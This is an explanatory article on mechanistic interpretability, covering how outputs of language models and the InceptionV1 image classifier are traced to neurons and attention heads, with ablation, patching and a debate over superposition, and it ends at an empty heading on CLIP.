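# Explaining how neural networks recognise objects and generate language, down to single neurons and attention heads

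## How an output is traced to single neurons and attention heads

A neural network is a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple non-linear functions. Training automatically sets its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers it contains. Nobody writes down the steps by which a trained network tells a cat from a dog or finishes a sentence. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those steps from the weights and from the numbers the network computes as it runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's working picture, in which the weights implement a learned algorithm and different parts of the network carry out different steps of it. The smallest parts researchers usually study are neurons and attention heads.

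Most of this work concerns two kinds of network. An image classifier is a function that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one number for each category it can recognise. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one number for every token in its vocabulary, as a score for how well that token would come next. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

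$$p_t = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. An output whose logit is $d$ higher than another's is $e^d$ times as probable. To generate text, a program samples one token from these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. A paragraph of generated text is therefore hundreds of separate outputs, and researchers nearly always explain one at a time.

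### Neurons

A neuron is a hidden unit that outputs a single number, its activation. In a convolutional network, the older design for images, the activation of neuron $c$ at position $p$ of the picture is

$$a_c(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_k \sum_\delta w_{c,k,\delta}\; a_k(p+\delta)\Big)$$

Here $k$ runs over the neurons of the layer below, $\delta$ runs over a small window of offsets around $p$, $b_c$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights do not depend on $p$, so each neuron applies the same detector at every position in the picture and produces a map of activations. Engineers call such a neuron a channel. The weights between two neurons are indexed by relative position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a large help in interpreting such a network. When 25 weights are laid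 out as a grid, a reader can see at a glance where one neuron excites the other.

Language models, and many newer image models, use a different design, the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and then an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which processes each position separately. The neurons sit in the MLP layer, typically four times as many of them as the vector has entries. A plain neuron computes

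$$n = g(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)$$

and adds the vector $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the running vector $x$ at its position. The function $g$ is ReLU or a smoother relative of it called GELU. Training fixes both weight vectors, and only $n$ varies from one input to the next. So $w_{\text{in}}$ settles what the neuron responds to, and $w_{\text{out}}$ settles what its activation does to everything downstream.

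Most current models have gated neurons instead. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing the single input vector with two and multiplying the results:

$$n = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,\times\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The neuron again adds $n\,w_{\text{out}}$ to $x$. To offset the extra weights, Shazeer cut the neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048. The error on held-out text (log-perplexity) still fell, from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with this variant, SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), SwiGLU is now standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, but the theoretical reasons it works are still poorly understood.

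The gate matters a good deal for interpretation because it lets a neuron subtract its output vector as well as add it. A plain ReLU neuron can only add, since ReLU never outputs a negative number, but a gated neuron subtracts when the gate term is positive and the up term is negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the word "again". In 67.7% of cases it had a positive gate and a negative up term, so it pushed the output away from "again", and the strongest of these cases came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The interpretable cases were the 17.34% in which both terms were negative. Their product is positive but small, since SiLU never falls below about −0.28, and the largest values appeared where "again" was a plausible next word, for instance right after "once".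 Researchers usually study a neuron by listing the texts on which it activates most strongly, and such a list would have missed these cases.

An earlier survey of 12 models by the same two researchers, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), compared what neurons detect with what they write. In early and middle layers, a neuron's input and output vectors tend to point in the same direction, so the neuron strengthens a direction it has detected. In later layers, the two vectors tend to point in opposite directions.

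### Attention heads

A neuron uses only the vector at its own position. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head outputs

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\; W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The numbers $A_{ij}$, called the attention pattern, are positive and sum to 1 over $j$. Each is the weight the head gives to position $j$ when computing its output at position $i$. In a language model, $j$ runs only over the current and earlier tokens. In a vision transformer, it runs over all the patches the model divides the picture into.

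Elhage and colleagues built their method on separating the formula's two halves. The query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where the head reads. The value and output matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there and in what form the copy arrives. A head's attention pattern may show that it always reads from the previous token without showing what it copies, so attention patterns alone are a poor guide to what a head does. If $A_{ij}$ is 0.9 but $W_O W_V$ shrinks the vector being read to almost nothing, the head has moved almost nothing. The query, key and value vectors often have a length $d$ of only 64 or 128, so one head carries a small part of what is available at the position it reads from.

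### Splitting a logit into contributions

Heads and neurons have one convenient property in common: each of them only ever adds a vector. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream. After the last block, the stream at the final position is

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{heads}} h + \sum_{\text{neurons}} n\, w_{\text{out}}$$

where the first term is the vector with which the last token entered the model. (Some models also add constant vectors, which would be one more term.) To get the logit of token $t$, the model takes the dot product of this vector with a fixed vector $u_t$. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out the consequence. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit is itself a sum with one term per head and one per neuron.

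There is one obstacle. Before the dot product, the model normalises the stream, dividing it by a number $\sigma$ that measures the stream's overall size and therefore depends on all the components at once. The other operations in the normalisation are linear and can merge into the neighbouring weights. Researchers get round the division by recording the $\sigma$ that occurred on the input in question and treating it as a constant. The contribution of a component $c$ to the difference between the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" is then

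$$\frac{(u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\cdot c}{\sigma}$$

This split is called direct logit attribution. The example below uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", and all its numbers and components are invented.

| Component | Rome | Paris | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "in" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Head A, reads from "Colosseum" | 4.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |
| Head B, raises all city names | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
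| Neuron N | 1.3 | 0.2 | +1.1 |
| Neuron M | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| All other heads and neurons | 2.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 |
| Total | 10.5 | 6.5 | +4.0 |

The lead of 4.0 makes "Rome" about 55 times as probable as "Paris". Neuron N contributes about 1.1 of that lead. Its gate term is 2, and SiLU(2) is 1.76. Its up term is 1.5, so its activation is 1.76 × 1.5 = 2.64. The dot product of its output vector with $u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$ is 0.83, and $\sigma$ is 2, so its contribution is 2.64 × 0.83 / 2 ≈ 1.1. With an up term of −1.5, the neuron would have raised "Paris" relative to "Rome" by the same amount.

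Head B shows why researchers prefer a logit difference to a single logit. It helps make the answer a city, but not Rome in particular, so it contributes nothing to the difference in the last column. However, the difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit fell, so checking both logits is useful.

Splitting the logit difference among a model's components can show which ones to examine further. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies transformers that sort elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, into two classes. Across 50 trained models, the second block's MLP layer contributed on average 3.2 times as much to the logit difference as the first block's MLP layer, and 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head. The investigation therefore turned to the neurons in the second block's MLP layer.

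The rows of such a table add up to the logit, but removing a component changes the logit by a different amount from the one in its row, because the removal also changes $\sigma$ and so rescales all the other rows. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap for every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. On 1,000 passages, they compared each head's row for the correct token with the actual change in that token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recomputed $\sigma$. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the actual change. The discrepancy vanished when they retrained the model to work with a constant in place of $\sigma$, which made it slightly less accurate. The error may matter less for ranking heads against each other on one prediction, since *Logit-Contribution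 Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats the rescaling as roughly the same for all of them.

The same work lists two larger omissions. A later head may read what an earlier head wrote and amplify or cancel it. A later MLP layer may also turn an earlier head's output from a vector that has no bearing on the answer into one that does, in which case the earlier head's contribution is counted as zero. In the invented example, neuron N may activate only because head A has copied over the information that the landmark is the Colosseum. The table gives head A 2.5, but removing head A would then also remove neuron N's 1.1. Researchers have to intervene on the model to find such indirect effects.

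### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means overwriting a unit's activation while the model runs and recording how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a collection of texts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for most units and can put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

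Ablation is also blunt. The stream at the end of "The Colosseum is in" reflects that the sentence is English, that it states where something is, and that the something is the Colosseum. Damage to a unit that carries any of these can spoil the answer. Activation patching isolates one of them by means of a second prompt that differs in a single word:

1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save its activations.
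2. Run it on "The Louvre is in" and note the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the value saved from the Colosseum run.
4. See how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", then repeat with other units.

The procedure finds only units that carry the difference between the landmarks, because whatever the two prompts share cancels out. Comparing the sentence with an Italian version would instead locate the units that carry its language, and comparing "is in the city of" with "is in the country of" would locate those that select which fact to recall. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that researchers repeat the patch across many layers, positions and prompt pairs rather than rely on a single result.

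They usually put the effect on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{Louvre}}}{\Delta_{\text{Colosseum}} - \Delta_{\text{Louvre}}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the logit of "Rome" minus that of "Paris". Suppose, to go on with invented numbers, that $\Delta$ is +4.0 on the Colosseum prompt, −3.0 on the Louvre prompt, and +0.5 on the Louvre prompt with head A's output patched in. The score is 3.5 / 7.0, or one half. Probabilities would make a worse scale. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an extra 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

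Patching activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether a unit is sufficient for the behaviour, while patching in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that activates only when both words are present raises the logit of "Prize". The other prompt is two random words. Patching the head's output from the Nobel run into the random run has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing, but patching the neuron's activation restores the answer. Patching either unit from the random run into the Nobel run destroys the answer.

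If either of two heads can do the same job, removing one shows no effect. In real models, some "backup heads" become active only when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup heads compensated for about 70% of the loss, so an ablation would show only 30% of the original head's effect. Path patching, a finer variant, separates a unit's direct effect from the effects that run through other units by changing only what the unit passes to one other unit.

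### Scoring a circuit

A set of units, together with the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one behaviour is a circuit. Two scores have become common for judging one. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define them with mean ablation and the logit difference. Let $m(M)$ be the average logit difference of the whole model, $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every unit ablated, $m(C)$ the value with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\overline{C})$ the value with the circuit itself ablated. Then

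$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Despite its name, completeness is better when it is lower, because it measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit. Suppose, again with invented values, that the whole model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.65 and the model without the circuit 1.2. Faithfulness is then 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9, and completeness is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. The circuit alone reproduces 90% of the behaviour, but units outside it can still produce 20%.

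Neither score means much without the size of the circuit, because the whole model counts as a circuit and gets perfect scores. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by a circuit that recovers 80% of the performance with 1% of the components than by one that recovers 90% with 10%. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some heads consistently push the output away from the right answer, as neuron M does in the table, and a circuit that leaves them out outperforms the full model. Both scores hold only for the prompts on which they were measured, which is one of several reasons why researchers dispute how much can be concluded from them.

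### Neurons with several meanings

Once a circuit scores well, the next step would be to write down what each of its neurons responds to. This is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons. A space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, concepts interfere with each other, and one active concept looks like faint activity in others. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, this interference is rare, and the benefit of representing more concepts outweighs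 it.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained a tiny network to squeeze a list of feature values $x$ into fewer numbers and then to recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

When all five features were usually present, the network, which had room for two, kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were usually absent, it stored more than two, at angles to one another. Without the ReLU, it never stored more than two. These results show that superposition can arise in a network under fairly natural conditions. They don't show how much of it there is in large models, and the toy study calls it very unclear what carries over.

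Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. A network might multiply two numbers using the identity $xy = \frac{1}{4}(x+y)^2 - \frac{1}{4}(x-y)^2$. Some of its neurons would then respond when either $x$ or $y$ is large and would look polysemantic to anyone who tested the two inputs separately, although the network stores only two quantities. Polysemanticity also depends on the model's design. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, and *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that neurons in these MLPs are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers. Many researchers have given up on single neurons and train a second model to re-express the activations as more readable "learned features". Others, including Arora and colleagues, argue that researchers dismissed neurons too early.

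### Three things "explained" can mean

Researchers who report that they have explained an output may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not support the next.

The most modest claim researchers make is that they have located the units responsible for an output. Ablation, patching and the faithfulness score all help test this claim. But researchers may find a circuit of 200 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.9 and still not know what any of those neurons does.

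Researchers also claim that they can describe what each unit does, for example that head A copies the identity of the landmark to the end of the sentence. This claim needs different evidence, including which inputs activate the unit and the direction of its output vector. Most importantly, researchers need to check that the description predicts the unit's activation on inputs that nobody used in writing it. Until a label passes this check, it is a guess, even if it is plausible. Sharkey and colleagues treat description and validation as separate steps.

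The strongest claim researchers can make is that they know the algorithm, meaning how the units together compute the output. Someone could label head A and neuron N correctly and still not know how the model gets from "Colosseum" to Italy. Sharkey and colleagues consider a mechanism understood when someone can use it to predict what the network will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal such as controlling the network. Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up Nobel circuit meets that standard, because anyone who knows that its neuron needs both words can work out the circuit's response to any two words without running it.

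## InceptionV1: from curves to cars in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network that Google researchers introduced in 2014. It takes a photograph and returns a logit for each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Over a hundred of those categories are dog breeds. A group around Chris Olah at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying this network and, from March 2020, published its findings in Circuits, a series in the online journal Distill. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with three claims, all of which they called speculative: networks consist of understandable features, the weights between features form understandable circuits, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third, such as curve-detecting neurons in AlexNet, VGG19 and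 a residual network.

The layers of InceptionV1 have names such as 3a, 3b and 4c, in order of depth. A number after a colon identifies a neuron, so 3b:379 is neuron 379 of layer 3b.

### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The best-studied neurons in the network are ten in layer 3b that respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied them for months, though they had expected to need only a week. They chose curves because curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Almost everyone accepts that networks have edge detectors, but many researchers doubted reports of neurons that detect ears or cars. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels.

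One way to learn what a neuron responds to is to make a picture that excites it. This is feature visualisation. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how the neuron's activation $a$ would change if each pixel changed slightly, and moves all the pixels in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\eta$ is a small step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. After many steps the picture is full of whatever activates the neuron. For the ten neurons in 3b this was always a curve, at a different angle for each neuron, even when the researchers added a term to the objective that rewarded variety. Everything in such a picture got there by raising the activation, so the method gives evidence about causes and not only correlations. But it shows only extremes, and a neuron that responds most strongly to curves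 might still respond weakly to something else in thousands of ordinary photographs.

When the network is run on ImageNet, 3b:379 activates in only 11% of cases. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, so it is usually well short of activating. The photographs with the highest values contain clear curves at the neuron's preferred angle. Weaker positive values come from curves that are too flat, tilted or broken, and values near zero come mostly from straight lines. The most negative values come from curves tilted more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

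Many of the top photographs for 3b:379 are of clocks, but the neuron's weights show that it detects curves rather than clocks. Before the ReLU, its value splits exactly into contributions from the layer 3a neurons at each position, much as a logit does, but without the complication of normalisation. When the researchers turned these contributions back into pictures, they got the curved parts of the photographs.

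Cammarata then took over 800 images, in equal numbers from different ranges of activation, and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. The categories were curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and images with no curve. The labels separated cleanly, and the more strongly an image activated the neuron, the more likely it was to show a curve. Some images activated the neuron even though Cammarata had seen no curve in them, but the contributions often revealed a faint one. Hours of looking at curves had also given Cammarata afterimages, which made faint curves hard to judge.

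The result looks weaker once the rarity of strong activations is taken into account. Most of the time 3b:379 is silent or barely active, and so many photographs fall in that range that it contains the majority of the images labelled as curves, too. *Curve Detectors* therefore gives no figure for the share of curves that the neuron catches. It weights each level of activation by its size instead:

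$$\text{share due to curves} = \frac{\sum_a a\,P(a)\,P(\text{curve}\mid a)}{\sum_a a\,P(a)}$$

$P(a)$ is how often the activation $a$ occurs, and $P(\text{curve}\mid a)$ is the fraction of images at that activation with the curve label. Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the neuron's total output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, which is plausible given the faint curves they found. But human labels still don't account for almost half the output of a neuron from the best-studied family in the network.

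### Turning and redrawing the curve

If the ten neurons detect one shape at ten angles, turning a picture should switch one off and the next one on. The researchers took photographs that excited one neuron, rotated them in small steps and recorded all ten activations. Each neuron's response, plotted against the angle, was a bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response fell, the next one's rose. The preferred orientations are unevenly spaced (even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart), with two large gaps on one side of the circle and smaller ones opposite. Neurons that respond to curves at two different angles partly fill the gaps.

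Photographs aren't labelled with the radius and angle of the curves in them, so the researchers also drew their own curves. The best of these plain drawings raised the activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet, and they matched the feature visualisation in angle and curvature. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference.

Drawings can also test how the neurons respond to shapes that are almost curves. Straight edges excite them somewhat, within a narrow range of angles, which makes sense if we think of a straight edge as a curve with an infinite radius. When the researchers drew sharp angles, a neuron responded if either arm lay along its preferred curve, and most strongly where both did. The strongest response grew each time they rounded the corner further, which would not happen if the neuron simply detected any shape with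 the right orientation.

Changes in a drawing's angle or radius that a person can barely see sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. "Curve at this angle" therefore describes well what excites the neuron in general, but poorly predicts its exact activation on a particular drawing.

### Reading the detector from its weights

All these tests treat the neuron as a box with an input and an output. The weights show how it is built. Layer 3a already contains simpler curve detectors, and each neuron in 3b combines them through a grid of 5 × 5 weights per earlier neuron. Between an early and a late detector for the same angle, Olah and colleagues found positive weights laid out along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. An invented grid for a detector of arches shows the effect:

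$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 0\\ -1 & 2 & 4 & 2 & -1\\ 3 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 3\\ 2 & -1 & 0 & -1 & 2\\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the early detector has activation 1 wherever a short piece of the right curve passes. An arch through the seven outer positive cells gives 4 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 18. A horizontal line along the second row gives only 6, even if the early detector responds to it at full strength. Early detectors for the opposing angle have negative weights along the same arc, so a curve that bends the opposite way lowers the value. This may be why the detectors in 3a respond faintly to curves turned by 180 degrees and those in 3b do not. A detector at another angle has the same arrangement of weights, rotated to match.

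These grids simplify the real network, where the outputs of 3a's neurons first pass through a smaller set of intermediate channels. The published weights are the product of both steps, which leaves out one ReLU. Olah and colleagues also mention many smaller weights whose role they do not understand.

Researchers who pick out the tidy weights from among thousands can fool themselves. To guard against this, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set every weight of a small network by hand, with no training. They followed the algorithm they thought they had found in InceptionV1, which builds curves from lines and lines from edges. They then showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and angles, and the hand-made neurons' responses approximated those of the learned ones. This supports the strongest of the three kinds of claim that researchers make about an output, knowledge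 of the algorithm, at least for one family of neurons. A harder test is to replace the learned neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones and measure how well it still classifies photographs, because later layers might depend on the small weights that the description leaves out.

### From parts to dogs and cars

The early layers also have a family of neurons that respond when one side of their field of view contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. Olah and colleagues had not expected these neurons and were confused by them at first. In hindsight their use is clear, since an object in focus against a blurred background has this contrast at its edge.

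Deeper in the network, the same methods revealed a circuit for dog heads that runs through four layers. One chain of neurons detects heads facing left and a mirror-image chain detects heads facing right, with negative weights between the two. A head excites a "head with neck" neuron only if it is on the correct side of the neck. Neurons at the end of the circuit take input from both chains, so they respond to two different but related patterns, a dog's head facing left and one facing right.

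The network also uses the position of parts to detect cars. Neuron 4c:447 responds to cars, and three of its inputs from layer 4b are detectors for car windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows excite it in the upper part of the grid of weights and inhibit it in the lower part, while wheels inhibit it in the upper part and excite it in the lower part. Car bodies excite it, most strongly in the lower part. The neuron adds up these contributions, so its value is high where windows sit above a car body and wheels sit below it. The weights imply that an upside-down car should excite the neuron much less than an upright one, which anyone can test by running the network on a photograph.

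### The cat-and-car neuron and the car among the dogs

The method was harder to apply to neurons such as 4e:55. Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They concluded that it responds to each of these separately, because feature visualisation had produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". Neurons like this make a circuit hard to read because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations.

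The car detector in layer 4c seemed to suggest an explanation. Olah and colleagues found that its output went mainly to a number of neurons in the next layer that otherwise seemed to detect dogs, rather than to another car detector, as one would expect. Because the network already had a neuron specifically for cars, difficulty telling cars from dogs could not explain this apparent mixing. They called it superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

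In an invented example of how this could work, four neurons each respond to a different kind of dog. A photograph of one of these dogs raises only its own neuron to 1, while a photograph of a car raises all four to 1. A later neuron that computes ReLU(sum − 2) outputs 2 for the car and 0 for any of the dogs. Another later neuron can detect one kind of dog by subtracting the other three neurons from that dog's neuron, which gives 1 for the right dog and, after the ReLU, 0 for the car. The four neurons can therefore represent five concepts, as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

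The two cases have come to stand for superposition well beyond the people who study image models. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* uses the cat-and-car neuron to introduce general readers to the problem that superposition is meant to solve. They are evidence of different things, though. 4e:55 shows at most that one neuron has several meanings, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways for that to happen without superposition. In one of them, the network stores no more concepts than it has neurons but stores them along directions that do not line up with single neurons. With two concepts $f_1$ and $f_2$ and the neurons

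$$n_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$n_1$ responds to both concepts, although there is room for each and they don't interfere with each other. The car feature in the dog neurons was better evidence because it seemed to show the network in the process of packing features into shared neurons. But *Zoom In* followed the car feature into the dog neurons without identifying a later neuron that recovered it.

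Evidence from early layers came later. The ten neurons in *Curve Detectors* had gaps between their preferred angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) looked for features that might fill them. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second model commonly used to find learned features, which keeps only a few of them active at once. This revealed additional curve detectors in the gaps, spread over several neurons, and split some neurons with several meanings into parts that were easier to describe. Both results would be expected if InceptionV1 stored more features than it has neurons.

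### Cammarata's second look

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the group's reading of both famous cases. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. The circuit in *Zoom In* was the only one of its kind that the group showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw. (The essay makes similar claims for language models, with about 90% of neurons in one of them having one main job.)

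On the new account, 4e:55 responds to a V shape. Gao Yunyi (2026), in *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!"), an article for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, gives the most detail on how Cammarata's team reached this conclusion. Feature visualisation optimises an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and may do so in odd ways. ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur can appear in the image even if the neuron mainly responds to something else. The team adjusted the constraints to keep the optimisation close to the activations that real photographs produce. It also looked at what lowers the neuron's activation. Fox faces, jets of flame, pointed car fronts and the spray from a fireboat raised the activation, while round things such as balls, wheels and round faces lowered it.

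This contradicts *Zoom In* outright, and the later account has some advantages. It uses both ends of the neuron's range, and flames and water jets have nothing to do with cats or cars. It also has a precedent in the neurons for fine detail beside smooth areas, which looked senseless until someone found the right description. But "V shape" is a loose label, and anyone looking for a V will find one in a great many photographs. The label would also have to cover cat legs. The work on curve detectors suggests a test. Researchers could draw plain Vs at various angles and widths, see whether they excite 4e:55 as much as cats do, and then check whether a cat's face with the V removed still excites it.

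Gao explains the car signal differently, saying that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical from left to right. They looked like dog neurons because ImageNet has so many dogs that feature visualisation tends to produce one. The team followed gradients through the circuit and ablated parts of it, with automated agents doing much of the work. Signals from cars and dogs seen head-on both pass through these neurons, then continue into separate later circuits for cars and for dogs.

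Superposition requires a later neuron that combines the whole set to recover "car", like ReLU(sum − 2) in the example with four dogs. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network uses the combination. If that is right, the case for superposition in this circuit fails, since a feature that no later neuron recovers is not stored in any useful sense. But this negative finding depends on how thoroughly the team searched. A later layer could recover the car feature weakly through many neurons at once, which would be easy to miss when removing connections one at a time.

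Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. During training, a neuron first responds to one thing and then branches out to related things. Gao gives the example of a neuron that at first responds to fields of yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

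Under superposition, a neuron's meanings can be any that rarely occur together, whereas under recursive generalisation each new meaning should be close to something the neuron already responded to. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training should then show the order in which the meanings arrived. Closeness is hard to judge, though, because people are good at finding links. If yellow, round and "seen in the same field" all count, one could probably connect most pairs of objects in a few steps. It would help to mix real neurons with artificial ones made by adding unrelated neurons together, and see whether judges who do not know which is which find shorter chains of links for the real ones.

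### The retrained network

The essay's broadest claim is about the whole network. In the last layer of the original InceptionV1, the group had found almost no easily interpretable neurons; Gao puts the usual estimate at 5%. Cammarata blames architectural flaws that overloaded the late layers, and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. In a version trained on the same data and at the same size, but with later, standard architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls it the first non-trivial network that "I feel I mostly understand". Gao names ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, as an architecture with the same property.

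These percentages do not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the tools improved as well. The low figure comes from viewing the old network with the old visualisations, and Gao reports that the network's readable share also rose considerably with the new ones. Cammarata partly separates the two effects. Retraining the original architecture still produced messy deep layers, so better tools alone were not enough. When Cammarata followed that network's least readable neurons through training, they had spread into related things. A clean modern network cannot settle this question about the old one, since a better architecture might simply avoid the conditions that lead to superposition.

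Varying the network's size tests superposition more directly, because superposition is supposed to come from a shortage of neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The small networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a large network had several for different kinds of car. In a more extreme test, described by Gao, the team cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. The layer has no bypass, so everything the later layers receive passes through those ten neurons. All ten could still be described. One responded to curves and rings at any angle, replacing the original ten curve detectors, and two others covered round shapes.

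That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a crowded layer fills up with unrelated things. The evidence would be stronger with a figure for how much accuracy the network lost. When the toy networks described earlier were short of room, they packed features together only if the features were rare, and otherwise dropped the less important ones. Ten tidy neurons might therefore mean that 3b has lost much of what it used to represent. Cammarata's team also has an answer to the sparse autoencoders. Gao reports that the autoencoders' learned features responded to a range of inputs several times as wide as the original neurons did, which suggests that the autoencoders created some of the features they were supposed to uncover. That does not yet explain why the extra curve detectors fell in the gaps between the known ones.

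The 99–100% figure comes from Cammarata, who also trained the network, and it depends on what counts as "easily interpretable". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay uses "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). For neuron 3b:379, Cammarata had labelled hundreds of images without seeing the activations, and the label still covered only 55% of the neuron's output. To get a comparable score for the retrained network, some people would have to write descriptions of its neurons and others would have to use them to predict activations on new photographs. Outsiders could do this, because Cammarata has put the network online for anyone to browse. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper from November, does test whether descriptions predict activations,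 but for neurons in language models.

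## CLIP: attention heads and neurons in a vision transformer

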